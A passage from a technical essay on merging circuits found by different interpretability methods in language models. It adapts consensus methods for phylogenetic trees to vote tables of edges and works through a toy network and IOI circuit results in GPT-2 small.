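A simpler rule is to have each method vote for the edges it selects in more than half of its runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with three runs of ACDC, and the accuracy of the circuits rose by about 5 percentage points. Larger models probably need more runs. In the smallest model they studied, with 70 million parameters, 68–73% of edges appeared in all three runs, but in the largest, with 1.4 billion, only 21–27% did. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring at least 100 bootstrap samples and an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable, a standard their own EAP-IG circuits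 did not meet. Each method should get one vote per edge, however many runs it needs. Otherwise 100 runs of EAP-IG, which take little compute, would outvote one run of ACDC.

Counting how many runs contain each edge can mislead at an OR gate. Suppose M2 searches the toy network many times, shuffling the order of the edges each time. It keeps only o1 in about half of the runs and only o2 in the rest. In ten runs, there is about a one-in-four chance of a tie. A rule that keeps only edges found in more than half of the runs would then drop both, and the circuit's output would fall from 2 to 1. If the gate had three inputs, each would appear in about a third of the runs, and with enough runs the rule would drop all three. Researchers should therefore also look for edges that replace one another. If every run contains exactly one of o1 and o2, the stable finding is "o1 or o2". Researchers can instead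 fix the order, which makes the choice stable but still arbitrary, as in the toy circuits of M2 and M3.

*Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image classifiers, repeats the search with 1,000 random deletions from the data and includes a component only if it turns up often enough. It counts borderline components as abstentions, so noise cannot flip them in and out of the circuit. For a vote across methods, recording the share of runs beside each vote is enough to distinguish 51% from 99% in later steps.

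Repeated runs remove only the errors that vary from run to run. Every resample of a flawed set of prompts has the same flaw, so M1 and M3 would keep selecting the false edge s. Resampling also does not separate mechanisms that the prompts mix together, which is why Wu and colleagues search each sentence template separately.

### Equal sizes

Two circuits of different sizes can have a low Jaccard overlap without contradicting each other. For example, if a 400-edge circuit contains all 100 edges of a smaller one, their overlap is only 0.25. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller circuit's edge count divided by the larger's.

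Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, therefore report a second measure beside Jaccard overlap, the intersection over minimum:

|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Intersection over minimum, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in the smaller circuit, equals 1 whenever one circuit contains the other. Two of Méloux and colleagues' circuits for Greater-Than have 10 and 28 edges and share three. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.086, although their sizes would allow up to 0.36. Their intersection over minimum is 0.3, so the difference in size explains part of the low Jaccard overlap, but most of the smaller circuit also lies outside the larger one. Intersection over minimum isn't useful alone, because the full graph scores 1 against any circuit.

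A difference in circuit size can also look like specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for copying rare and common words. In their largest model, the circuits found on rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common ones, while the circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits' edges. On subject–verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of five models.

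A researcher can cut a list of EAP-IG scores at any length, but has to run ACDC or Edge Pruning again for each new size. The contest that Nikankin and colleagues entered used nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe. Once two circuits have the same size c, it is also simple to correct their overlap for chance. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010), a review of methods for picking out informative biological measurements, gives Kuncheva's index:

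(r·m − c²) / (c(m − c))

where r is the number of shared units and m the number available. The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Two circuits of 24 components in a 234-component model that share nine of them have a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 and an index of 0.30.

Counting one method's circuits at several sizes as separate votes would be a mistake. When circuits are nested, their intersection is just the smallest one, as *CIRCUS* (2026) points out. *CIRCUS* combines different pruning settings of a single attribution graph, and avoids this problem by tightening the node threshold while loosening the edge threshold.

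Circuits of the same size can differ widely in how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. When Bayat Makou and colleagues cut EAP-IG's list to the size of ACDC's circuits, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, against 79–99% for ACDC. They needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. This is partly because taking the top-scoring edges can leave disconnected pieces. Researchers can match circuits by size or by faithfulness, and the two may give different votes. It is safer to count votes at several matched sizes and note which circuits fail to reproduce the behaviour at each size. A vote from a circuit that fails is weak evidence, especially when it is a vote against an edge.

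### One unit

All the circuits must also be made of the same things. Translation is possible, but every direction has a cost.

| From → to | Usual rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edges → components | Keep a component if any of its edges is selected | Which of its connections matter |
| Components → edges | Keep every edge between selected components | Adds edges that no method selected |
| Paths → edges | Keep every edge on a selected path | Which edges belong together |
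| Features → MLP blocks | Keep a block if it holds a selected feature | What the block contributes to this task |
| Edges at each token → edges | Keep an edge if selected at any position | Where in the text it acts |

A list of components supports a much weaker claim than a list of edges, so a researcher should not turn it into edges and count those as votes. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran only the edges that recurred in every circuit for a model, then added all the other outgoing edges of the components involved. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. In the largest model, most of the component version's accuracy therefore came from the added edges.

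Translating a feature circuit into MLP blocks, so that it can be included in a vote with an EAP-IG circuit, may also discard whatever was particular to the task. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own feature circuit lowered accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did, by 28.3% of the original accuracy. Neuron circuits showed a similar gap, but circuits of whole components did not.

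A path runs from the input to the output. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) find circuits by removing one whole path at a time, because patching an edge disturbs every path that uses it. Suppose heads A and B both feed head C, which feeds D and E. These four edges are compatible with four paths, so a vote on edges cannot show whether only A→C→D and B→C→E matter. But GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths, even without distinguishing queries, keys and values, so a table of paths can list only those that some method has reported.

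Token positions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which traces how models do arithmetic and check it, selects edges and computes overlap separately at each position in the prompt. To compare such a circuit with one that doesn't distinguish positions, a researcher has to merge the positions.

A common count does not solve any of this. MIB measures circuits of different kinds on one scale by a weighted number of edges:

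|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|, summed over the edges u→v in C

where Nᵤ is the set of neurons in component u and N_C the set of neurons in the circuit. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and a quarter of its neurons counts as a quarter of each. This makes sizes comparable but does not show whether two circuits contain the same parts. In a test that Seth and colleagues ran with their toolkit, *CircuitKIT* (2026), EAP-IG kept 371 of 528 nodes in a Llama model in one run and 825,754 of 1,179,648 neurons in another, about 70% in both cases. Both circuits scored a perfect 1.00 when the researchers patched the rest of the model. On a stricter test of whether the circuit suffices alone, they scored 0.35 and 0.24.

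The best unit for comparing circuits is usually the finest one that most of the methods examined directly. For ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, that is the edge between components. Attribution graphs fit badly into a table of these edges, so it may be better to leave them out of the vote among the methods and use them afterwards to explain what information the chosen edges carry.

### Signs and scales

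A plain vote needs only a list of selected edges. Scores matter for cutting a ranked list to a chosen size and for weighting votes.

At the first point, the sign of the scores can change the circuit. MIB ranks edges by signed score when it rewards performance and by absolute score when it measures distance from the full model, so one list of scores gives two circuits. Nikankin and colleagues also tried a compromise that reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the top positive edges and fills the rest by absolute score. Whichever rule researchers choose, they should use it for every method.

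Scores must be comparable before they can be averaged across methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues averaged scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning in another entry to the contest, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). They assumed that the first three were already comparable because all of them estimate the effect of patching an edge. Edge Pruning's masks have no sign, so they assigned one in two ways, either using the sign of the EAP-IG score or computing whether a larger mask value would help or hurt the behaviour. Using the EAP-IG sign makes the methods less independent, which is a drawback for voting. These methods were already linked, however, because Edge Pruning also started from EAP-IG scores.

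To set those starting values, they ranked the absolute scores within each layer and rescaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1. This removes differences of scale, but it also removes differences between layers, so the top edge in a layer that hardly matters gets the same value as the top edge in a decisive one.

Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita, was harder to compare with the other methods. Each of its scores is an edge's share of what a component receives, so the scores for the edges into any one component always add up to 1. Mondorf and colleagues rescaled the other methods' scores in the same way. If one component has incoming edges with scores of 8 and 2, and another has 0.08 and 0.02, both have 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, which hides the fact that the first component matters a hundred times as much. A single cut-off across the whole graph no longer makes sense, so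 they had to build the circuit backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring edges into components already chosen. The combination did worse than EAP-IG alone, and they left it out of their entry.

Putting scores on a common scale will not make two methods agree on what is important. The EAP-IG and RelP scores that Li and Subramani computed for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Rank correlation ignores scale, so a common scale would not raise it.

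### The vote table

The results can now go into a table with a row for each unit and a column for each method. An entry is 1 if the method selected the unit, 0 if it examined the unit and rejected it, and ? if it did not examine it. Support is the number of 1s divided by the number of 1s and 0s. All four toy methods examined every edge:

| Edge | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
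| a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| o1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/4 |
| o2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/4 |
| d1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |
| d2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/4 |

The false edge s has the same support as the two real edges of the OR gate, so no rule based on support alone can separate it from them.

If M4 had never examined a1, M4's entry would be ? and the edge's support would be 3/3 instead of 3/4. A circuit file that lists only the selected edges does not show whether a missing edge was rejected or never examined, so each method needs a second list of everything it could have selected. In the original attribution graphs, for example, the attention patterns are frozen, so every edge into a query or key should get a ?. Biologists usually deal with such gaps by using supertrees.

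Some of the zeros ACDC produces should be recorded as ? instead. Once its search has deleted every edge out of a component, noising the edges into that component cannot change the model's output, so ACDC deletes those edges too, whatever they do in the full model. Their absence is therefore not evidence that they are unimportant.

M4 did test edges a1 and a2, but it gave both a 0 because it denoised them one at a time, and that test cannot detect an edge of an AND gate. It is better to keep these zeros than to change them to ?, because in a real model nobody knows in advance which edges belong to AND gates. Recording the direction of patching at the head of the column lets a later step take it into account.

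### Trees, clades and splits

A phylogenetic tree is a branching diagram of how species are related. The species are at the tips, and each fork represents a common ancestor of the species that branch from it. In a rooted tree, one point represents the common ancestor of all the species. A clade is a group containing all of an ancestor's descendants and nothing else. In the tree of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, humans and chimpanzees form one clade, and adding gorillas gives a larger one.

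Cutting a branch of a tree with no root divides the species into two sets, and biologists call this division a split. Here, the inner branch separates humans and chimpanzees from gorillas and orangutans.

Trees built from different genes often conflict, and ten species alone have 34,459,425 possible rooted trees in which every fork has two branches. Two whole trees would rarely match, so consensus methods vote on clades instead. This works because a rooted tree is fully determined by its clades, and because any two clades in the same tree are either nested or separate, so no tree can contain both {human, chimpanzee} and {chimpanzee, gorilla}.

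### Edges in the place of clades

The first way to apply tree consensus to circuits is to treat each circuit as a tree and each of its edges as a clade. The vote table stays the same, and any rule that counts clades across trees can count edges across circuits. This preserves which nodes each edge connects and in which direction, so a1 still runs from A1 to B1.

But edges, unlike the clades of one tree, can overlap without one containing the other, as a1 and a2 do at B1. Any set of edges makes a graph, but that graph may compute nothing. If a vote keeps a1 and drops a2, the AND gate never opens, and if it keeps o1 but drops d2, the signal never reaches the output. So although the strict or majority consensus of several trees is always a tree, a consensus of working circuits may not work, and a researcher has to run it to find out.

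### Groups of components as clades

The second way is to turn each circuit into a real tree, with components at the tips and the output as the root. In the toy network, a simple recipe is to group each component with everything that feeds it inside the circuit. M1 then has the group {A1, A2, B1}, and its other components hang from the root singly. Leaving aside s, the four circuits give these groups:

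| Group | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2, B1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A4, B2} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A3, B2} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {A3, A4, B2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These groups are true clades, so the guarantees of tree consensus apply. However, they lose the direction of information flow, since {A1, A2, B1} does not show which component feeds which. All four methods agree on the edges d1 and d2, but these edges form no group, so the vote excludes them.

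Redundancy also causes more trouble when the circuits are compared as groups rather than as edges. One circuit can contain both of the edges o1 and o2, and each has a support of 2/4. The groups {A4, B2} and {A3, B2} overlap, but neither contains the other, so no tree can include both, and none of the three groups for the OR gate has more than one vote.

The recipe also fails in a real transformer, where one component usually feeds several others. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act on more than one name mover, so the groups around two name movers would overlap. A researcher could instead measure how similarly each pair of components behaves, for example when disabled, and apply hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups. This always returns nested groups, even if the model has no such hierarchy, and the result depends on the measure of similarity. Edges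 are therefore the better default. Grouping is worth the extra work when methods pick different heads that do the same job and the researcher wants to know which heads belong together rather than how they are connected.

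## Keeping only what every method finds

The simplest way to turn the vote table into one circuit is to keep only the edges that every method selected. The equivalent for evolutionary trees is the strict consensus tree, which Bryant defines in *A Classification of Consensus Methods for Phylogenetics* as the tree that contains exactly the clades found in every input tree.

One of Bryant's examples can be restated with apes in place of letters. The first tree groups chimpanzees with gorillas, then adds humans and finally orangutans. The second groups humans with chimpanzees, then adds gorillas and finally orangutans. The trees disagree about the closest pair, but both contain the clade {human, chimpanzee, gorilla}, so the strict consensus keeps that clade and leaves the order inside it open. A third tree groups humans with chimpanzees, then adds orangutans and finally gorillas. It lacks the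 shared clade, so the strict consensus of all three trees has no groups left, and every species branches directly from the root, a shape biologists call a star. The strict consensus does not record that two of the three trees group humans with chimpanzees.

*Tree edit distance for leaf-labelled trees on free leafset* notes that the strict consensus of many input trees easily becomes a star. Sometimes a few species cause this. *Using Information Theory to Detect Rogue Taxa and Improve Consensus Trees* (Smith, 2021) shows that "rogue" species, whose position is uncertain, can hide strong evidence about how the other species are related.

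The rule carries over directly to circuits, although no published work appears to apply it across different discovery methods. The strict consensus of k circuits is their intersection,

C∩ = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

which contains the edges with a 1 in every column of the vote table. An unstable edge does less harm here than a rogue species does in a tree, because its absence from one circuit removes only that edge. A bad method does more harm. The intersection can't be larger than the smallest circuit, so one method that returns almost nothing leaves almost nothing.

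### Fewer false edges, and fewer real ones

The argument for keeping only the edges that every method finds is that independent errors rarely coincide. Bryant gives this as a reason to trust clades that several trees share, since independently derived trees are unlikely to have clades in common by chance. If each circuit-finding method wrongly selects 1% of the irrelevant edges in GPT-2 small, and the methods err independently, a single circuit contains about 325 false edges, because nearly all of the model's 32,491 edges are irrelevant to any one task. The intersection of two circuits contains about three false edges, and the intersection of three most likely contains none.

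In general, if each of k methods independently selects an edge with probability p, the edge is in the intersection with probability pᵏ. This applies to real edges too. If each method finds a real edge 80% of the time, three methods all find it 51% of the time and ten methods only 11%. Adding another method, however good, can only shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged.

In one case from statistics, intersecting does find the right answer. The Lasso is a form of regression that selects a few variables and gives the rest a coefficient of zero. *Bolasso* (2008) runs it on many bootstrap samples and keeps only the variables that every run selects. Bach (2009), in *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap*, proves that with enough data this gives exactly the right variables, if the penalty is set so that each run almost certainly selects all the true ones. Individual runs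 may also select irrelevant variables, since the intersection will remove them.

Circuit discovery does not meet that condition. A method that noises one edge at a time misses every edge of an OR gate, no matter how much data it uses.

In the network science paper *FastEnsemble*, Tabatabaee, Wedell and colleagues (2025) tested how many runs of one clustering algorithm should have to agree. They were looking for communities, which are densely connected groups of nodes, and kept a link only if enough runs put both of its ends in the same community. On random networks with no real communities, requiring all the runs to agree was best at preventing false ones. On benchmark networks with real communities, thresholds of 80% and 90% gave the best accuracy overall. Like Bach, they combined repeated runs of one method, so their results don't show how well unanimity works when different methods miss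 different things.

### What is left of the toy network

The four toy methods do have different blind spots. The table shows how their intersection changes as they join one by one.

| Methods included | Edges that all of them found | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | a1, a2, d1, d2, s | 1 |
| M1, M2 | a1, a2, d1, d2 | 1 |
| M1, M2, M3 | a1, a2, d1, d2 | 1 |
| M1, M2, M3, M4 | d1, d2 | 0 |

M2 used different prompts from M1, so adding it removes the false edge s. After that, requiring every method to agree removes only real edges. d1 and d2 remain and connect B1 and B2 to the output, but no surviving edge leads into B1 or B2. The circuit therefore outputs 0, although M2 and M3 each gave the full output of 2. Voting on groups of components does no better, because no group has all four votes and the strict consensus tree is therefore a star.

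M4 is the only method that found the whole OR gate, but adding it to the intersection removes the AND gate without restoring the OR gate. The same problem can arise between methods that patch in the same direction. M2 and M3 both use noising, but they kept different edges of the OR gate, so the intersection of their two working circuits outputs only 1.

The two surviving edges, which are not the most important in the network, survive because they feed a sum and both noising and denoising find additive edges. Intersecting the two results therefore tends to keep additive edges and drop edges that feed gates.

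Requiring unanimity also does not remove errors that the methods share. If a researcher had only M1 and M3, which used the same flawed prompts, the intersection would contain s with a support of 2/2.

After intersecting circuits, Chen, Jin and colleagues keep only the edges that lie on a complete path from the input to the output. If no edges remain, they conclude that the intersection contains no valid circuit. This check would catch the broken result here by discarding d1 and d2, but it would not catch every failure. The edges a1 and d1 would pass because they form a complete path, even though the AND gate cannot activate without a2.

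### One graph pruned under many settings

*CIRCUS*, by Swapnil Parekh, is the fullest published use of strict consensus on circuits. Parekh prunes one attribution graph under many settings, each with a threshold for nodes and a threshold for edges. An edge's support score is the share of settings under which it survives. Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Other edges with a score of at least 0.5 are "contingent", meaning they may be alternative pathways worth reporting beside the core. Parekh treats the rest as noise.

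With three nested settings, the core was the same as the tightest setting's circuit on all 50 test prompts in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts were short factual completions, such as capital cities and sums. Crossing the thresholds avoids nesting. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of their edges, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps more nodes but a smaller share of their edges. With nine such settings, pairs of pruned circuits had an average overlap of 0.33, and the core matched a single setting's circuit on only 8 of the 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and none of 20 in Llama 3.2 1B.

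Parekh reports that the core is about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned circuits. This figure seems to come from the three nested settings, which gave a core of 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union. If so, it compares only the tightest setting with the loosest and is not evidence for the consensus. A run with 25 settings gave a core of roughly 180 to 265 edges.

The cores from nine settings retained 81% of the graph's total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. But in Gemma, they retained more influence than random samples of the same size from the union on only 37 of 50 prompts, so retained influence is a crude measure of a circuit's quality.

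A patching experiment gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, then measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Replacing every node in the union gave a shift of 34.2, so the core reached 57% of this ceiling. The core's nodes matter, but the remaining 43% of the effect depended on nodes that the unanimity rule had removed. The experiment tested only nodes, so it does not show that the core has the right edges.

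The consensus core is built from several settings, and the best of these for each prompt beat it on 44 of the 50 prompts in Gemma and 14 of the 20 in Llama. The margin was small, with the core's share of influence always within about 0.02 of the best setting's. Parekh argues that nobody could know the best setting without already knowing the right answer for each prompt. But if "best" means retaining the most influence, as it does in the other comparisons, a researcher could compute how much each setting retains and choose the highest.

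Parekh's study varies the settings of one method rather than comparing methods. Every pruned circuit comes from the same graph, with the same features, edge weights and frozen attention patterns. If the transcoder misrepresents an MLP block, a false edge can survive every setting and score 1. A perfect score therefore shows only that an edge doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, not that another method would also find it. The approach adapts stability selection, a statistical technique that can limit the rate of false findings, but Parekh notes that this guarantee doesn't apply to a fixed list of settings.

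Agreement falls further when researchers vary more than the thresholds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Pravin Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices, including the discovery objective, the replacement activations and the measure of success. The 7,561 usable combinations produced 3,218 distinct circuits, and the median pair shared 4% of their edges. A third of the combinations returned circuits of 10 edges, so the intersection of all the circuits could have at most 10 edges.

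### Twenty circuits for one task

Those circuits varied widely in quality. Chen, Jin and colleagues instead intersected circuits that all perform the task well. They ran DiscoGP 20 times on IOI in GPT-2 small from different random starting points. The circuits had 987 edges on average and chose the right name on 99.95% of prompts. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them. When the researchers added their penalty for reusing edges, 11 of 7,382 did. The table shows how many edges all the circuits shared after each number of runs.

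| Runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 897 | 292 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 20 |
| With penalty | 918 | 213 | 105 | 41 | 25 | 13 | 11 |

These are repeated runs of one method, so they provide little evidence of how far different methods agree. Without the penalty, about a third of the first circuit's edges reappeared in the second, yet ten runs still had 32 edges in common. They would probably have had none in common if every edge had the same one-in-three chance of reappearing each time. With the penalty, the number of shared edges stayed at 11 from the sixteenth run onwards. Evidently a few edges appear in nearly every run, while most appear in only some.

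Unlike the intersection in the toy network, these intersections work. With every edge except the 11 set to zero, the network chose the right name more than 90% of the time. One likely reason is that each of the 20 circuits had to perform the whole task alone, so each had to contain a complete route from the input to the output. M1 and M4 had no such requirement, and each found only half of the mechanism. *Query Circuits* (2025) also finds a part shared by seven IOI circuits, but its intersection is over prompts. One circuit is for the whole task, and the other six are for a single prompt and five paraphrases of it.

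How many edges are kept depends on the loss used in the search. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning repeatedly, all the runs shared 226 of 787 edges under its usual loss, but only 35 of 644 under the loss that rewards only the right answer.

How much two results agree also depends on the unit being compared. Bryant points out that two trees can agree about many sets of three species without sharing a single clade. Similarly, the two IOI circuits overlap by only 4.1% in their edges but by 64.2% in their components. However, each circuit uses about 70% of all the components, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. A strict consensus of components would therefore be larger than one of edges, but much of it could be due to chance.

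### A three-edge core

Chen, Jin and colleagues then searched the 11 edges for the smallest set that still performs the task. They found three edges that form a chain:

input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from 0. The MLP block feeds the head's value input. With only these three edges kept, the model chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

Two results suggest that the three edges are a true core. Removing them from the circuits found with the penalty lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers forbade these edges during the search, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

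However, the IOI prompts mix two templates. In the ABBA template, the repeated name is introduced second, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the BABA template, it is introduced first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers searched each template separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three edges. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only when the two templates are pooled.

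One objection to that conclusion is that each template alone is an easier task. The right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and always the second in BABA prompts, so a circuit found on one template could output the right name based on its position, without detecting which name is repeated. The failed search on the mixed prompts suggests that this happened, because a circuit that identified the repeated name would work on both templates, and the search could have found it. However, the search is not exhaustive, so it may have missed such a circuit. Running each single-template circuit on the other template would test this directly, because a circuit that relies on position would output the wrong name almost every time.

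Even if every circuit for the mixed task needs the three edges, they may not show how the full model works. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. If the edges formed a simple chain, removing one would stop the signal, and removing a second would make no further difference. Part of these edges' effect must therefore involve other routes through the model.

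Head 10.7 is also a surprising place to find a core, because Wang and colleagues classified it as a negative name mover, which in the full model attends mostly to "Mary" and makes that answer less likely. A possible explanation is that the three-edge circuit sets the head's query and key inputs to zero, so the head attends equally to every token. If it then lowers the score of each name it attends to, the score falls more for "John", which occurs twice, than for "Mary", which occurs once. The circuit would then get the right answer from how often each name occurs, which is not how the head behaves in the full model. This shortcut would work on both templates and be available to any circuit run with everything else set to zero. Repeating the 20 searches with corrupted activations instead of zeros would show whether the core survives.

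## Keeping what most methods find

Under strict consensus, one method that misses what the others find can remove a whole gate from the toy circuit. Majority rule makes this less likely by keeping whatever more than half of the inputs contain. Margush and McMorris introduced it for evolutionary trees in 1981. Cotton and Wilkinson (2007) describe its result as the only tree that displays all the groupings found in most input trees and no others.

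No group appears in all three ape trees, but two of the three group humans with chimpanzees, and two of the three contain the clade {human, chimpanzee, gorilla}. The majority-rule tree therefore joins humans and chimpanzees first, then adds gorillas and finally orangutans, whereas the strict consensus was a star.

### Why majority clades form a tree

Each clade wins or loses its own vote, so it isn't obvious that the winners should fit together on one tree. The proof that they do is short:

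1. Take k trees of the same species, and let A and B be clades that each appear in more than k/2 of them. The two counts add up to more than k, so at least one tree contains both A and B.
2. Any two clades of a single tree are either nested or separate. A and B are therefore nested or separate, and so is every other pair of majority clades.
3. Take any majority clade and list the larger majority clades that contain it. Any two clades on this list share species, so one must contain the other. The list is therefore a chain, and its smallest member is the parent of the clade. Joining every clade to its parent gives a tree.

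The third step works for any set of clades, however chosen. Bryant states the general result that clades fit on one tree if and only if every pair is nested or separate.

The first step needs *more* than half. Suppose one tree contains {human, chimpanzee} and another contains {chimpanzee, gorilla}. Each clade appears in exactly half of the trees, but no tree can contain both. Nelson proposed a lower threshold, keeping every clade found in at least two trees, on the premise that one tree can be wrong but not two. Bryant notes that such clades may conflict, in which case the method gives no tree.

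A majority-rule tree often leaves many relationships unresolved, so biologists have ways to add clades with less support. *Graph-Based Method for Constructing Consensus Trees* (Torquet, Jansson and Tahiri, 2025) describes the most common one, the extended majority rule, which goes through the remaining clades in order of support and adds each one compatible with those already chosen. Ties in support can make the result arbitrary. Bryant gives an example in which a standard program returns one of two trees depending on their order in the input file.

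### Why majority edges may not form a circuit

The first step of the proof also holds for edges. If two edges each appear in more than half of the circuits, at least one circuit contains both. The proof fails after that step because whether a circuit works depends on more than pairs of edges. A signal needs a whole path from the input to the output, and an AND gate needs all of its inputs.

Suppose three methods return three circuits, each of which works because any one complete path is enough:

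- input → A → B → output
- input → A → C → output
- input → D → B → output

Two of the three circuits contain the edge from the input to A, and two contain the edge from B to the output. Every other edge appears only once. The majority circuit therefore contains only these two edges, with no path from A to B. No method found this circuit, and it cannot carry a signal from the input to the output, although each of the three original circuits can.

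A higher threshold would help, but it has to rise with the size of the mechanism. If a mechanism needs m edges, and each of them is missing from fewer than k/m of the k circuits, then fewer than k circuits lack any of the edges, and at least one circuit has them all. That requires a support above

1 − 1/m

for every edge. For pairs this is one half, which is why majority rule suits trees. For the 68 edges of the Greater-Than circuit it is 98.5%. With four methods and a mechanism of four or more edges, only unanimity would do, and unanimity has already failed on the toy network.

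Nobody appears to have published this argument for circuits, but the general problem is familiar in voting theory. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies how to combine several directed graphs into one, and which properties of the inputs are sure to survive. One property it covers is seriality, which means that every node has at least one outgoing edge. Majority voting can destroy seriality. If three methods agree that a component matters but each finds a different outgoing edge for it, each edge gets only one vote in three, and the component is left with no outgoing edges.

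Endriss and Grandi also generalise Arrow's theorem, the classic result on the limits of voting. They prove that, for many kinds of graph, copying one fixed input and ignoring the rest is the only rule that meets some basic requirements and always preserves the required properties. The theorem does not directly cover whether a circuit works when run alone, but copying is the only rule discussed so far that is guaranteed to return a working circuit, provided that the copied circuit works.

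The extended majority rule also doesn't work for edges. It stops adding clades when the remaining ones conflict with those already on the tree, but edges never conflict in this way, so the rule would add every edge that any method found.

One useful property of majority rule does carry over to circuits. Bryant cites a proof by Barthélemy and McMorris that the majority-rule tree is a median of the input trees, meaning that it minimises the total number of clades that appear in the consensus or in an input tree but not in both. The same holds for edges. Including an edge adds one disagreement for every circuit that lacks it, and leaving it out adds one for every circuit that has it, so following the majority minimises disagreements. A majority circuit is therefore as close as possible to the circuits that went into it, but that doesn't guarantee that it works.

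### Majority rule on the toy network

Of the seven toy edges, d1 and d2 have four votes, a1 and a2 have three, and o1, o2 and s have two. Keeping only the edges with more than half of the votes gives

a1, a2, d1, d2

and an output of 1. This is better than the strict consensus, which output 0, because M4 alone can no longer remove the AND gate. But the OR gate is missing, and M2 and M3 each output 2 without any help from the other methods.

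Lowering the threshold to "at least half" restores o1 and o2, which raises the output to 2. It also adds s. On this network, the rule keeps everything that any method found.

The median property cannot break the tie either. The four-edge majority circuit, the true mechanism and the circuit with all seven edges each have eight disagreements in total with the four inputs, because an edge with two votes out of four adds two disagreements whether it is included or left out. Starting with all seven edges and testing them one at a time would not help either. Removing s changes nothing, but removing o1 also changes nothing, because o2 is enough to open the gate.

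The result depends heavily on which methods take part. The next table adds a fifth method to the other four.

| Methods | Edges with a majority | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| M1 to M4 | a1, a2, d1, d2 | 1 |
| M1 to M4 and a second method like M4 | a1, a2, o1, o2, d1, d2 | 2 |
| M1 to M4 and a second method like M1 | a1, a2, d1, d2, s | 1 |

Adding a second denoising method raises o1 and o2 to three votes out of five and leaves s with two, so the majority vote recovers exactly the true mechanism. Adding a second noising method that uses the same flawed prompts as M1 instead gives s a majority, and o1 and o2 fall further behind. The second case is more likely in real research, because researchers usually run the methods that are easiest to obtain, and several of those are variants of EAP.

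### Voting on paths and groups

To avoid gaps, a researcher could count votes for whole paths instead of edges. Any path with a majority is complete, so the broken circuit with only a first and last edge could not occur. In that example, however, each path has only one vote out of three, so the result would be empty.

Longer paths make this worse. In the IOI circuit, a path from the input through a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover to the output has four edges. If a method finds each edge 80% of the time, independently, it finds all four only 41% of the time. A majority vote would then tend to keep every edge but reject the path as a whole. Path voting does not protect gates either, because an AND gate needs at least two paths, one for each input. It changes nothing on the toy network, where the paths through a1 and a2 have three votes and those through o1 and o2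 have two, the same as their edges.

Voting on groups of interchangeable edges is more promising. M2 found o2, M3 found o1 and M4 found both, so three of the four methods found at least one input to the OR gate. Voting edge by edge splits this support, leaving o1 and o2 with two votes each. If the unit is "o1 or o2", its support is 3/4. The majority then contains the AND gate, the OR gate and both edges to the output, and still excludes s.

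However, a researcher has to know which edges are interchangeable before counting. Evidence that two edges are interchangeable could be that repeated runs keep one or the other but never both, or that they come from heads with the same function. Grouping every edge that enters the same component would be wrong, because it would treat a1 and a2 as substitutes when the AND gate needs both.

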